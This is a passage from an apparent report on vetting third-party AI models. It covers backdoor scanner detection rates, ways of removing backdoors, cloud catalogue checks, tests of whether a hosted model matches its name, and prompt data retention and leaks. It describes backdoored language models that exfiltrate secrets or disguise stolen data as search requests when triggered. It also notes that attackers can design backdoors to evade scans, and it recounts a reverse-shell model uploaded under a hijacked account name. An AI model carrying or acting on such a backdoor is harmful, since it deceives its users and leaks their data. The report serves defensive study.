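| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 660,000 |

A pass divides the risk by about 6.6 in every row, but only for this kind of backdoor. Bulut's method caught 6 of 15 fine-tunes that sent an extra request, so for those a pass would lower the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,600. It never caught one-character changes to a server's name, so a pass is no evidence that a model is free of them.

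An organisation that rejected every flagged model would mostly be rejecting clean ones, so it makes more sense to follow up a flag with a different test. Repeating the same test helps less. When Bulut had the language model review the seven wrongly flagged fine-tunes again, with a different description of the customer's wishes, it flagged five of them a second time. A better follow-up is the check that runs the model on six example tasks. Between them, the two checks caught all 47 backdoors. If their errors on clean models were unrelated, which is an optimistic assumption, a fine-tune that both flagged would be bad about 86% of the time.

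### Why a perfect score on a few clean models proves little

Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which sounds like a false positive rate of zero. But if the true rate is $p$, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is $(1-p)^{13}$. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

$$
p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21.
$$

The test is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a scanner that wrongly flags about a fifth of clean models.

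This range is far too wide for an organisation scanning many models. With the scanner's 88% detection rate on fixed outputs and the same assumption of one bad model in 1,000, every flagged model would be bad if the false positive rate were really zero. If the rate were 21%, only about 0.4% of flagged models would be bad.

By the same formula, a scanner would have to scan 299 clean models without flagging any to show that its false positive rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The clean models also need to resemble the ones the organisation will scan. Testing a scanner on 300 fine-tunes of one small model would provide little evidence about its false positive rate on a large model from another developer.

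### What the test results leave out

A detection rate depends on both the scanner and the backdoors used to test it, but these calculations treat it as a fixed property of the scanner. In the published tests, researchers planted almost all of the backdoors themselves. A real attacker may have more time, fewer poisoned examples and a different goal. Without a sizeable collection of backdoors from real attacks, nobody can check how much these differences affect detection rates.

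Researchers also tend to build a scanner around the backdoors they have, as Bulut did with redirected web requests. An organisation should therefore ask a vendor which behaviours and triggers its tests included, and treat a clean result as evidence about those only. An attacker who knows how a scan works can often design a backdoor to avoid it, so published detection rates are probably higher than a scan would achieve against a determined attacker.

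Multiplying the miss rates of several scanners gives their combined miss rate only if their misses are independent. In that case, two scanners that each miss 15% of backdoors would together miss only about 2%. But scanners that all look for a fixed phrase will tend to miss a backdoor triggered by a topic, and methods that subtract the base model all miss a backdoor that was already in that model.

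### Scanning the version that will run

A scan result applies only to the exact weights scanned, but organisations often change those weights afterwards by compressing the model, fine-tuning it on their own documents or merging an adapter into it.

Fine-tuning is the most obvious risk because new training data can introduce a backdoor. Compression adds no data, but it rounds every weight, which can change the model's answers to some inputs. A backdoor might become weaker or stronger, and the traces a scanner looks for might change too, so a scan of the full-size model is only indirect evidence about the compressed one.

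The practical remedy is to scan the model after all fine-tuning, merging and compression, and to record the hashes of the scanned files so that the system loading the model can refuse any others. Scanning the original model is also useful, because some methods need uncompressed weights and problems found early are easier to trace. The record should also cover the chat template, since a changed template could in principle introduce a trigger.

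Each new version of a model needs a new scan, even if the changes look small. This can become expensive when a supplier updates a model every few weeks, which is a good reason to stay on one version until a newer one offers some benefit.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If scans are unreliable, an organisation might instead assume every model has a backdoor and try to remove it. Fine-tuning on clean data, the usual first idea, often fails to do this, as it did in *Sleeper Agents* and in Khilar's tests. Choudhary and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on their image classifiers varied too much to rely on.

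Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a developer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that standard fine-tuning cannot change at all. An adopter would probably notice that the model learned nothing from the new data, but a developer might protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the model free to learn.

More forceful treatments tend to damage the model. Khilar's backdoor made a model agree with users' wrong answers. Subtracting a general tendency to agree from the weights cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3% without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 87% to 67%. A narrower edit stopped the early layers from responding to the word that Khilar's scan had recovered. It met strict limits on both attack success and damage in 14 of 17 models. This edit depends on the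 scan finding the right word, and in one model the scan returned "capital", which the model needed for answering questions about capital cities.

An organisation can also use *distillation*, training a model it trusts on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. If the trigger never appears in those prompts, the new model has no examples of the hidden behaviour to copy. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that methods that retrain a model are too expensive to use at scale and often need adjusting for each model. The new model may also lack some of the abilities that made the original worth adopting.

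For some simple tasks, a backdoor can provably be removed without being detected. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo some limit, say 100, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To calculate 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 38, and asks the program for 7 + 38 and 5 − 38. It answers 45 and 67. The user then asks it to add those, and it answers 12, which is 112 modulo 100. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

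Addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The program almost never receives the original question, so it hardly matters if its answer would have been wrong. The proofs for machine learning cover tasks whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. Writing a contract or fixing code follows no such formula, and nobody has shown how to extend the guarantee to language models.

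An adopter who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure whether any treatment worked, because the attack success rate can be calculated only from inputs that contain the trigger. Even if the adopter knows one trigger and can test it, the model may have another. A treated model therefore needs the same restrictions on data, tools and network access as an untreated one.

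## What cloud providers check, and why organisations rely on them

Few organisations that adopt third-party models can examine the weights with any confidence, and many rely on a cloud provider for part of the vetting. Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Model Garden each offer models from many developers. The checks these providers describe mostly cover the models' files and the machines that run them. Only Microsoft appears to advertise "backdoor detection", and none of the examples it gives is behaviour hidden in the weights.

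### What Microsoft checks before listing a model

Microsoft says it runs four scans on its "highest-visibility" models before release. The first checks the files for malware, and the second checks for published and newly discovered software vulnerabilities. The third, backdoor detection, checks for signs of supply-chain attacks "such as arbitrary code execution and network calls". The fourth checks the model's layers and tables of numbers for tampering or corruption. A model's card in the catalogue shows whether Microsoft has scanned it.

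A buyer could easily misread the third item. The backdoored AISLE models only write text, so a scan for those two things would pass them. Microsoft described the Foundry scan as a defence against malware when it announced its research scanner for poisoned weights, and it treated poisoning as a separate problem. The integrity scan looks at the weights, but Microsoft doesn't explain what the scan compares them with. Without a trusted original, a scan can spot damaged or missing numbers much more easily than it can spot a careful fine-tune.

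The same four descriptions appear in a 2024 post co-written by Hiep Dang of HiddenLayer, whose scanner Microsoft had adopted for the catalogue. At the time, the scanner did not cover customers' own fine-tunes, models imported directly from Hugging Face, or proprietary models that Microsoft ran as a service, such as OpenAI's. Microsoft now has a separate tool that looks for malware, unsafe operations and exposed passwords or keys in models that customers upload to its Azure cloud.

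Microsoft checked DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, more thoroughly. Experts studied the source code, and *red teams* (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) probed the running model. The red teaming is the only check in Microsoft's description that clearly tests behaviour before listing. The model card had no label for these extra checks, so customers could not tell from a card whether a model had received them. Microsoft also gives no detection rates for its scans, so customers can't estimate how much a pass should lower their suspicion, although Bulut's published results do allow that estimate.

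### What Amazon and Google check

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a platform called SageMaker for building and running models. According to its documentation, AWS checks its ready-made containers, which run the models, and the model packages sold in its marketplace against CVE, a public list of known software flaws. This can reveal an outdated library with a known security hole, but not an unlisted flaw or a problem in a model's learned behaviour, which CVE does not cover.

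Google Cloud tests its own containers and keeps scanning them for vulnerabilities. It scans the weight files of featured partners "to ensure authenticity". For models from Hugging Face, it relies on scans by Hugging Face and the outside company that Hugging Face uses. Google's Model Garden blocks models that those scans label unsafe, but customers can still deploy models labelled suspicious or able to run remote code. Google recommends that customers review such models thoroughly before deploying them.

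A Google customer who picks a Hugging Face model therefore gets the same scans as anyone who downloads it from the hub, plus a block on models with the worst results. The block is only as accurate as the scan labels, which Qin and colleagues found unreliable.

The providers also have controls that work after listing:

| Control | Who describes it | What it examines or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, vulnerability and "backdoor" scans | Microsoft, for its highest-visibility models | Files |
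| Integrity or authenticity scan | Microsoft; Google, for featured partners | Files, including the weights |
| Hugging Face's scans | Google, for models from the hub | Files |
| Container scans | AWS and Google | The running environment |
| Red-teaming before listing | Microsoft, for a few models | Source code and behaviour |
| Separation from the developer | AWS and Microsoft, with exceptions | The running environment |
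| Content filters | Microsoft and AWS | Behaviour, in prompts and answers |
| Access policies and activity logs | All three | Who uses which model, and when |

After a model is listed, content filters are the main control on its behaviour. Microsoft says that it turns on filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by default for language models that it hosts and bills by use, though customers can switch them off. Customers who run a catalogue model on dedicated virtual machines have to add the filters themselves. These filters are not designed to detect a line of code that contacts the wrong server.

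### Models a provider sells and models it only lists

According to its documentation, Foundry has more than 1,900 models in two groups. Microsoft hosts and sells the first group directly. It has evaluated these models against its responsible AI standards, and it provides support and guarantees a level of service. The second group, "models from partners and community", makes up the vast majority of the catalogue. The providers of these models typically validate and maintain them, and the amount of support varies.

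The second group includes hundreds of models from Hugging Face, but also well-known models such as Anthropic's Claude. So even if a buyer only uses models from Foundry, Microsoft may not have evaluated any of them.

Google similarly distinguishes between featured partners and models from Hugging Face. Either catalogue may list a model only because customers asked for it and it runs. Foundry has a button for requesting models.

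### Isolation, access controls and logs

Bedrock's separation of models from their developers is perhaps its strongest published control. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into an account that only the Bedrock team controls. AWS's *Data protection* states that developers have no access to these accounts, so they cannot see customers' prompts, the model's answers or Bedrock's logs. AWS also blocks the model's container from sending customer data out over the network.

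These measures work whether or not the weights contain a backdoor. They mainly remove one of the five conditions for a leak listed earlier, the path out of the network. But a customer who connects the model to an email account gives it another path out, and AWS has no reason to block messages that the customer has authorised the model to send.

Microsoft also runs catalogue models in virtual machines on its own servers and says that model developers have no access to them. Claude is an exception. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Azure's machines and one on Anthropic's, and Anthropic operates the service in both. Customers pay and log in through Microsoft, but Anthropic processes their prompts.

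Bedrock also had an exception. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Claude Fable 5 only if they agreed to share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic. AWS has since changed the arrangement, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now states that AWS stores any retained prompts itself and does not share them with model developers. A customer who read the promise only before June would have missed both changes.

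All three providers let a customer restrict which models its staff can use. On Google's cloud, administrators can allow only models that the organisation has vetted. In AWS's Bedrock, they can block a model across every account in the company. Such controls matter more now because, according to AWS, staff no longer have to request access to each Bedrock model before using it, although existing blocks still apply. However, AWS's instructions for blocking DeepSeek models do not work on copies that employees import themselves or run directly on rented machines.

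Logs record who called a model and when, and some can also store the prompts and answers. They may be the only way to find out which input activated a backdoor, though they don't prevent it from activating.

### Why organisations use a provider anyway

It is unclear how many firms obtain models through a cloud catalogue rather than going directly to a developer or downloading the weights. Public evidence about why they choose one route over another comes mostly from companies selling these services and from individual practitioners, so it can show which reasons are plausible but not how common they are.

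The most obvious reason organisations rely on cloud providers is that few buyers can audit a model's weights themselves. The results of the Jane Street contest support this. But the providers' ordinary scans don't audit the weights either.

A better argument for relying on providers is that customers share the cost of checking. If a thousand customers want the same model, it makes little sense for each to scan the same files, and a large provider can afford tools and specialists that a small hospital cannot. This probably makes customers safer from malware. However, Microsoft's four scans cover only its most visible models, so customers save least on obscure models, about which they have the least other information. Also, if the provider's scanner misses something, every customer gets it.

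Existing paperwork seems to matter at least as much. When a company buys software from a new supplier, lawyers negotiate a contract, security staff send questionnaires, and somebody checks that the supplier meets industry rules. A company that already uses a cloud provider has done most of this. InfoQ attributes Bedrock's success with procurement and legal departments to its promise that data would stay within AWS. Microsoft makes a similar sales argument in its announcement of Claude in Foundry, claiming that most company AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data, not model quality. Customers can also count spending on Claude towards their existing Azure spending commitments.

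Existing approvals extend to many hosted models. Microsoft applies Azure's privacy and security commitments to the catalogue models that it hosts and bills by use. When AWS added DeepSeek-R1 to Bedrock, it told customers they could download AWS's compliance certificates for use with the model. But such certificates cover how the provider runs its service, such as how it controls staff access and encrypts data, so an auditor can correctly certify a service that runs a backdoored model.

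The approvals also don't cover everything in the catalogue. In April 2026, Meyer asked on Microsoft's support forum whose terms governed the data that Anthropic kept from Claude users in Foundry (*Clarification Need*, 2026). A Microsoft moderator replied that Anthropic's terms, Microsoft's terms and a commercial agreement between the two companies all applied, and that no single document covered everything. Anthropic has since offered the model on Azure's machines, but InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because Anthropic processes the data.

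Under the published terms, cloud providers take on less liability than buyers may hope. Microsoft classes models from other companies as "Non-Microsoft Products" with their own terms, and each model's licence determines how far its developer is accountable for the model and its answers. Customers remain responsible for choosing a suitable model, reading its documentation and obeying the law. AWS likewise holds customers responsible for what they put into Bedrock and what they generate with it.

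Cloud companies divide security duties under the *shared responsibility model*. The provider secures the buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer secures its data, settings and user accounts. This division does not clearly make either party responsible for backdoors in an AI model's weights. Unless a contract assigns that risk differently, a customer should assume that it bears most of it.

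Avoiding blame, as distinct from legal liability, is a plausible motive for relying on a cloud provider, though people are unlikely to admit to it in a survey. After an incident, a manager may find it easier to defend choosing a model from a major provider's catalogue than downloading one from a stranger's account. The motive is reasonable if the provider checked more than the manager could have.

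Finally, staff already know the platform. They can use the same logins, permissions, bills and monitoring tools, which makes basic errors less likely. But they can also trust familiar tools too much. The setting that shared Bedrock prompts with Anthropic belonged to a newer part of the service, which kept its records under a different name from the rest of Bedrock. According to InfoQ, security tools that monitored only the usual records would not have detected someone turning the setting on.

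### Whether reliance adds evidence about the weights

One objection is that using a catalogue moves trust from the developer to the cloud provider without producing any evidence about the weights. If nobody has searched a model for backdoors, copying it to a Microsoft server doesn't make it less likely to have one.

Microsoft acknowledges to customers that no scan can detect all malicious action, and compares using a third-party model to buying any other third-party software. It says trust may come partly from an intermediary such as Microsoft, but mainly from the customer's own view of whoever made the model. Microsoft also relies on containment. It describes a model as software running in a virtual machine, with no "magic powers" to break out, and says Azure already defends itself against hostile programs in virtual machines every day.

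Containment works well against malicious code but poorly against backdoors in agents. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, describes a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which hid a backdoor in a small open-weight model. When the team used the model with OpenAI's programming tool Codex CLI, the model handed over a project's passwords and keys when the trigger appeared. Running the model in a cloud provider's perfectly sealed virtual machine would not have prevented the theft, because the model only had to send an instruction back to the tool, which could already read the files.

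Providers could supply more evidence about where the weights came from. Markovic reports that joint guidance published by Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026 advises organisations to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk. A provider could do this check when it receives a model and publish the hashes of the files it runs. Customers could then compare these hashes with those of the developer's original files, and apply the results of any public audit of those exact files. This would not detect backdoors, but it would link the hosted copy to a model that others can search for them.

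### Abandoned names that reached the catalogues

In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, showed that a catalogue could deliver a different model from the one its provider had listed. This could happen because Hugging Face identifies models by account name followed by model name. If the owner deleted the account, anyone could register the same name and upload a model under the old address.

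A second version of the problem is harder to notice. When one company buys another, it may move the models to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and those programs download the stranger's model.

Unit 42 searched Google's Vertex AI, which included Model Garden, for models whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. It found several that Google still marked as verified with a green tick. The tick meant that Google had verified that the model could run on Vertex AI, but it did not confirm who now controlled the model's name. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container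 running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

The same test worked in Microsoft's catalogue, then called Azure AI Foundry. The researchers obtained the permissions of the machine running the model, which would have given an attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the tests. Unit 42 also found reusable names in Google's model hub Kaggle and in thousands of open-source projects.

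Scanning models before listing them would not have solved this, because the attacker's files did not exist at the time. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them, a fix SC Media also reported. Someone who registered an account name within hours of its release could in principle avoid detection until the next check. Unit 42 mentions no comparable fix in its account of the Azure test, and it warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk.

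Customers can protect themselves by *pinning* the model, which means requesting one exact version by its identifier. Hugging Face derives this identifier from the contents of the repository, so a stranger's new repository will not contain it, and the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. For sensitive work, Unit 42 recommends scanning a model and then keeping a copy in storage the organisation controls.

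### Flaws that could expose one customer to another

Cloud providers run many customers' work on the same equipment and rely on software to keep the customers apart. AI services make this harder because customers expect to upload their own models, which can contain code. The security company Wiz argues in *SAPwned* that running customers' models is equivalent to running arbitrary code, and that AI services are therefore more prone to flaws in this separation.

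Wiz found such flaws at three companies. At Hugging Face, it used a specially made model file to get into the company's infrastructure. Wiz investigated because it worried that an attacker could use a malicious model to reach other customers' material. At Replicate, which runs models for developers, a flaw could have exposed every customer's prompts and results, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*. Wiz reported it to Replicate in January 2024. SC Media reported that the German business software company SAP had fixed flaws in its SAP AI Core service that could have given an attacker access to other customers' sensitive data.

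Researchers found these flaws by looking for them, and none of the reports cited here describes criminals using them first. None of the three services is one of the big catalogues, but larger providers have had related problems. SC Media described how Unit 42 deployed a malicious model in a test environment on Vertex AI, gained more powerful credentials, and copied the other models stored there. Google fixed the flaws. The risk was to the organisation that deployed the malicious model, which could have had its private fine-tuned models stolen after one careless download.

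Some flaws are in the programs customers use to upload models, not in the cloud itself. In May 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* disclosed two flaws in the part of its SageMaker software that checks whether a model's files are intact. One of them left sensitive information stored in readable form. VPN Central's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison* describes a flaw in Google's equivalent software that could have let an outsider replace a model while a customer was uploading it with the default storage settings. Google has fixed this flaw too, but the fix only helps customers who update the software on their own machines.

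These cases show that providers have to keep testing their isolation, and that a customer should not upload an untrusted model to the same environment as its valuable ones. They are not evidence that a cloud is less safe than an organisation's own servers, which may have flaws nobody is looking for.

### Testing whether a hosted model is the one advertised

Studying an open-weight model's public weights helps a catalogue customer only if the provider runs the same model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes the names of hosted models as claims, because the customer sends a name and a prompt and gets back text plus whatever other information the provider chooses to include.

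Providers have a reason to run something else, because a smaller or heavily compressed model costs much less to run, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). The paper adds that companies that resell access may pass requests to dozens of other services with different levels of compression. A difference can also come from an honest mistake, such as a wrong setting. *DiFR* (2025) cites Moonshot AI's tests of companies that hosted its Kimi K2 model. Some hosts' use of software tools was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. The comparison used fairly coarse statistics, so it shows that something was different but not what.

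To look for such differences, a tester can send the same prompts many times to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, running the copy on a rented machine for a few hours. The two will rarely give identical answers because models choose words partly at random, so the tester has to compare the whole spread of answers. One measure is the *energy distance*. If $X$ and $X'$ are two answers from the trusted copy, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the hosted model, and $d$ measures how different two answers are, then

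$$
D = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(X, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(X, X')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y, Y')].
$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, "red" and "blue", and that $d$ is 0 when two answers match and 1 when they don't. The trusted copy outputs "blue" 70% of the time and the hosted model 50%. Then $D = 2(0.5) - 0.42 - 0.5 = 0.08$. If both output "blue" 70% of the time, $D$ would be zero. Small samples rarely give exactly zero, so the tester should also compare two batches from the trusted copy to see how much $D$ varies by chance.

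*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) used energy distance to compare several providers that offered the same named model. Each provider's results were more similar to each other than to any competitor's, so the test could identify which provider was answering. The model's behaviour therefore differed slightly but consistently between providers. The comparison did not show which provider, if any, was running the model incorrectly.

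A dishonest provider could try to recognise test prompts and send them to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that tests with unusual prompts are vulnerable to this. In its own method, the tester scores an answer from the hosted model and ranks it against many answers from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the hosted answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the hosted answers tend to rank near the top or bottom over many prompts, the models differ.

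A provider could also use the cheaper model for only some requests. If it answers 5% of requests, 60 independent test requests have about a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. If it answers 1%, the tester needs about 300 for the same chance. These are minimums, because one answer from a compressed copy often looks just like an answer from the original. *Ventor-QTest* also distinguishes constant differences from those that come and go, such as when a service sends requests elsewhere at busy times, which a test run only at a quiet time could miss completely.

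A provider that cooperates makes the test much more precise. The apparent randomness in a model's answers comes from a *seed*, a starting number for the software that makes the random choices. In one standard method, the software picks the token

$$
y_t = \arg\max_{v} \left[ \log q_t(v) + g_t(v) \right],
$$

where $q_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $g_t(v)$ is a random number determined by the seed. Anyone who has the same model and the same seed should get nearly the same tokens, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. *DiFR* uses this to check answers after the provider has sent them, and reports strong detection of compressed models, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs. The check adds no work for the provider, and a customer needs to examine only a random sample of answers.

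A mathematical proof can also show that a particular model produced an answer, but generating one is still too slow for normal use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that it takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

A closed model has no public copy to compare against, so a customer can only check whether the model has changed since the last test. This is still worthwhile, because the customer's earlier vetting may not apply to a changed model. If the provider reveals the probabilities that the model gives to a few fixed answers, the customer can record them and repeat the measurement later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cites research from 2022 that found significant changes in a third of the commercial machine learning services tested, though that was before large language models became common.

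None of these tests can rule out a backdoor. If a provider runs a backdoored model unchanged, the hosted copy will match the public weights. If somebody has added a backdoor to the hosted copy alone, the two will still give similar answers until a prompt contains the trigger. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 comparison of such tests, covers providers that swap models at random or recognise standard benchmark questions, so it is a useful guide to what a tester should vary. It makes sense to send ordinary work prompts from an ordinary account at irregular times, and to keep doing so after the contract is signed.

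## Self-hosting an open model compared with using a hosted one

A customer can test whether a hosted model's answers match those of a trusted copy, but the tests don't show what the provider does with the prompts. An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't depend on a provider's promises about how prompts are handled. However, it has to secure the server, which many self-hosters have done badly.

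### One document, three routes

Suppose a company wants a summary of a confidential merger agreement. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines, use the same model from a cloud catalogue, or send the document to a developer's closed model. The model needs readable text in all three cases, so ordinary encryption protects the document on its way to the server and in storage, but not while the model processes it.

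If the company runs the model on its own machines, the document crosses the internal network to a server, which holds the text in memory. The *serving software*, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, may also write the text to a log. The company's administrators and anyone who breaks in can read both the memory and the log. The company decides how long to keep the log, and a court would normally have to ask the company for the document. If the company rents the machines, the cloud provider also has physical control of them.

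With a catalogue model, the cloud provider's machines process the text, and the model's developer normally receives nothing. AWS's *Data retention* described three settings for Bedrock in June 2026. Under the strictest, AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage. Under the default, AWS may keep them if the model's terms call for it, but does not pass them to the developer. The third setting permits sharing with developers that require it. If a model needs more retention than the customer allows, Bedrock refuses the request and returns an error.

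With a closed model, the developer usually runs the service and processes the text. If the customer buys access through a cloud company, either the developer or the cloud company may handle the data, as the different arrangements for Claude on Bedrock and Foundry showed. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists two versions on Google Cloud, one where Anthropic handles the data and one where Google does, so the customer has to check which it is buying.

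| | Own machines | Open model in a cloud catalogue | Developer's closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the document | The organisation's administrators | Also the cloud provider, within its own access rules | Also the developer or the cloud company that runs the service |
| Where copies may remain | The organisation's logs and backups | Also the provider's logs | Also the logs of whoever runs the service |
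| For how long | As long as the organisation chooses | From no time at all to whatever the model's terms require | Often up to 30 days, and longer for flagged content |
| Who could receive a legal demand | The organisation | Also the cloud provider | Also the developer and any cloud company that holds a copy |

Data kept in a nearby data centre can still be subject to another country's laws. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities with a valid warrant can require a US provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

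### Two common errors about self-hosting

Running a self-hosted model does not send documents to the company that made it. Weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection. The serving software turns the document into numbers, combines them with the weights, and returns the resulting text to whoever asked for it. The maker does not learn that the model is in use. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of self-hosted servers, describes weights as files that people copy and build into systems "the releasing lab will never observe". The same is true of a model from a distrusted country.

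Data can still leave through malicious loading code or an ordinary feature of the serving software. For example, Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, also offers cloud models, and anyone who selects one is using a hosted model.

Self-hosting does not make a backdoored model safe. The weights are the same wherever they run, so a trigger has the same effect on a company's own server as in a cloud. This matters most when the model has tools or network access. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a backdoored agent that disguises stolen user details as an ordinary search request. Disconnecting the server from the internet would block that request, but the protection would come from the network settings, not from owning the machine.

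### What developers keep, and for how long

OpenAI does not train on data that customers send through its API (the interface through which programs use a model) unless they opt in. By default, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can contain prompts and answers. Customers can ask OpenAI to approve them for *zero data retention*, under which it does not keep the content of their requests.

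Even with zero retention, what OpenAI stores depends on which features a customer uses. OpenAI will not keep the merger agreement if the company pastes it into a prompt. But zero retention does not cover the separate file-storage feature, so if the company uploads the agreement there, OpenAI keeps it until the company deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the company has set. OpenAI also offers to store data in some countries, such as Australia, Canada and Japan, where it does not promise to run the model.

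Anthropic does not keep API prompts or answers by default, except for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic requires their prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform because, it says, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. It does not train on retained data without the customer's express permission. If its automated systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

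In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed another way to look for patterns across requests. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine it there. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach.

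The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic is introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in a customer's own cloud storage, and some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until they move to that option. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice, and in some of those cases its staff may read content its systems have flagged. A customer that depends on zero retention should recheck the terms whenever it changes models.

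### Courts, bankruptcies and export controls

A court can override a provider's deletion policy. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The order applied even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it.

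According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored copies of their requests to preserve. The affected users were not accused of anything and had no part in the lawsuit.

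An order that the judge filed on 9 October 2025 ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* notes that the order still contained exceptions. Later in October, OpenAI was still holding some user data from April to September 2025. It said that only a small legal and security team could access the data and that it would not give it to the newspaper "at this time". So if a company sent its merger agreement through the ordinary API in June 2025, expecting deletion within 30 days, OpenAI could still have had a copy months later.

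A provider can also fail and sell its data along with the business. The chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, and in December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval. The company said user data would move to the buyer, except for the data of users under 18. Character.AI served consumers. A business customer may have more control, but only if its contract says what happens to stored data when the provider is sold.

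Customers can lose access to a hosted model, too. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, so businesses that relied on either model had to manage without it for 19 days. Customers also lose access through ordinary commercial decisions, though with more warning, as when OpenAI shut down its video-generation API in September 2026. A company that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after its maker withdraws it, although new legal restrictions could still prevent this.

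### Hosts that leaked prompts

Retention terms describe what a provider intends to do with prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports an unusually direct test of what happens to them. The security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a fake secret. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the findings, every prompt contained a unique web address and a unique login key for an empty Amazon account. If a person or program visited the address or tried the key, the researchers could tell which prompt it had read.

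The researchers found evidence of break-ins at at least three AI providers, none of which knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them. At one, intruders took every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys planted in them within hours. At two others, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) includes the quote "A privacy flag doesn’t help when the attacker is already inside". Zero retention doesn't prevent this kind of theft because a provider that stores nothing still has to hold the prompt in memory while it answers.

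Dragos also tested resale markets, where the cheapest seller handles each request, and found sellers reading customers' prompts in their logs. Some of the sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.

Many of the affected requests had passed through intermediaries. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers one interface to models run by many hosting companies. Every company that forwards a request can see the whole prompt and answer, so a privacy setting has to work at each step. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model services, some as a precaution. The company found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, acknowledged that its security software had recorded web addresses from some requests, including zero-retention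 ones, and visited some of the addresses. It said it had since switched this off for the routes concerned and deleted the records.

Dragos sells security products and did not name the compromised providers, so outsiders cannot check every claim. But OpenRouter acted on the findings, and it links to incident notices from three hosts. One, from the hosting company Together, concerns leaked prompts from June and July. The results don't show how common leaks are among the large cloud catalogues, but they are a good reason to send sensitive documents directly to a known host and to leave passwords and keys out of prompts.

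### What a self-hosting organisation gains and takes on

A self-hosting organisation controls its data and can also inspect the model, because it has the weights and activations that most of the scans and audits described earlier require. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it, so a provider's unannounced changes cannot make the vetting out of date. Unlike a hosted model, it can also run on a machine with no internet connection.

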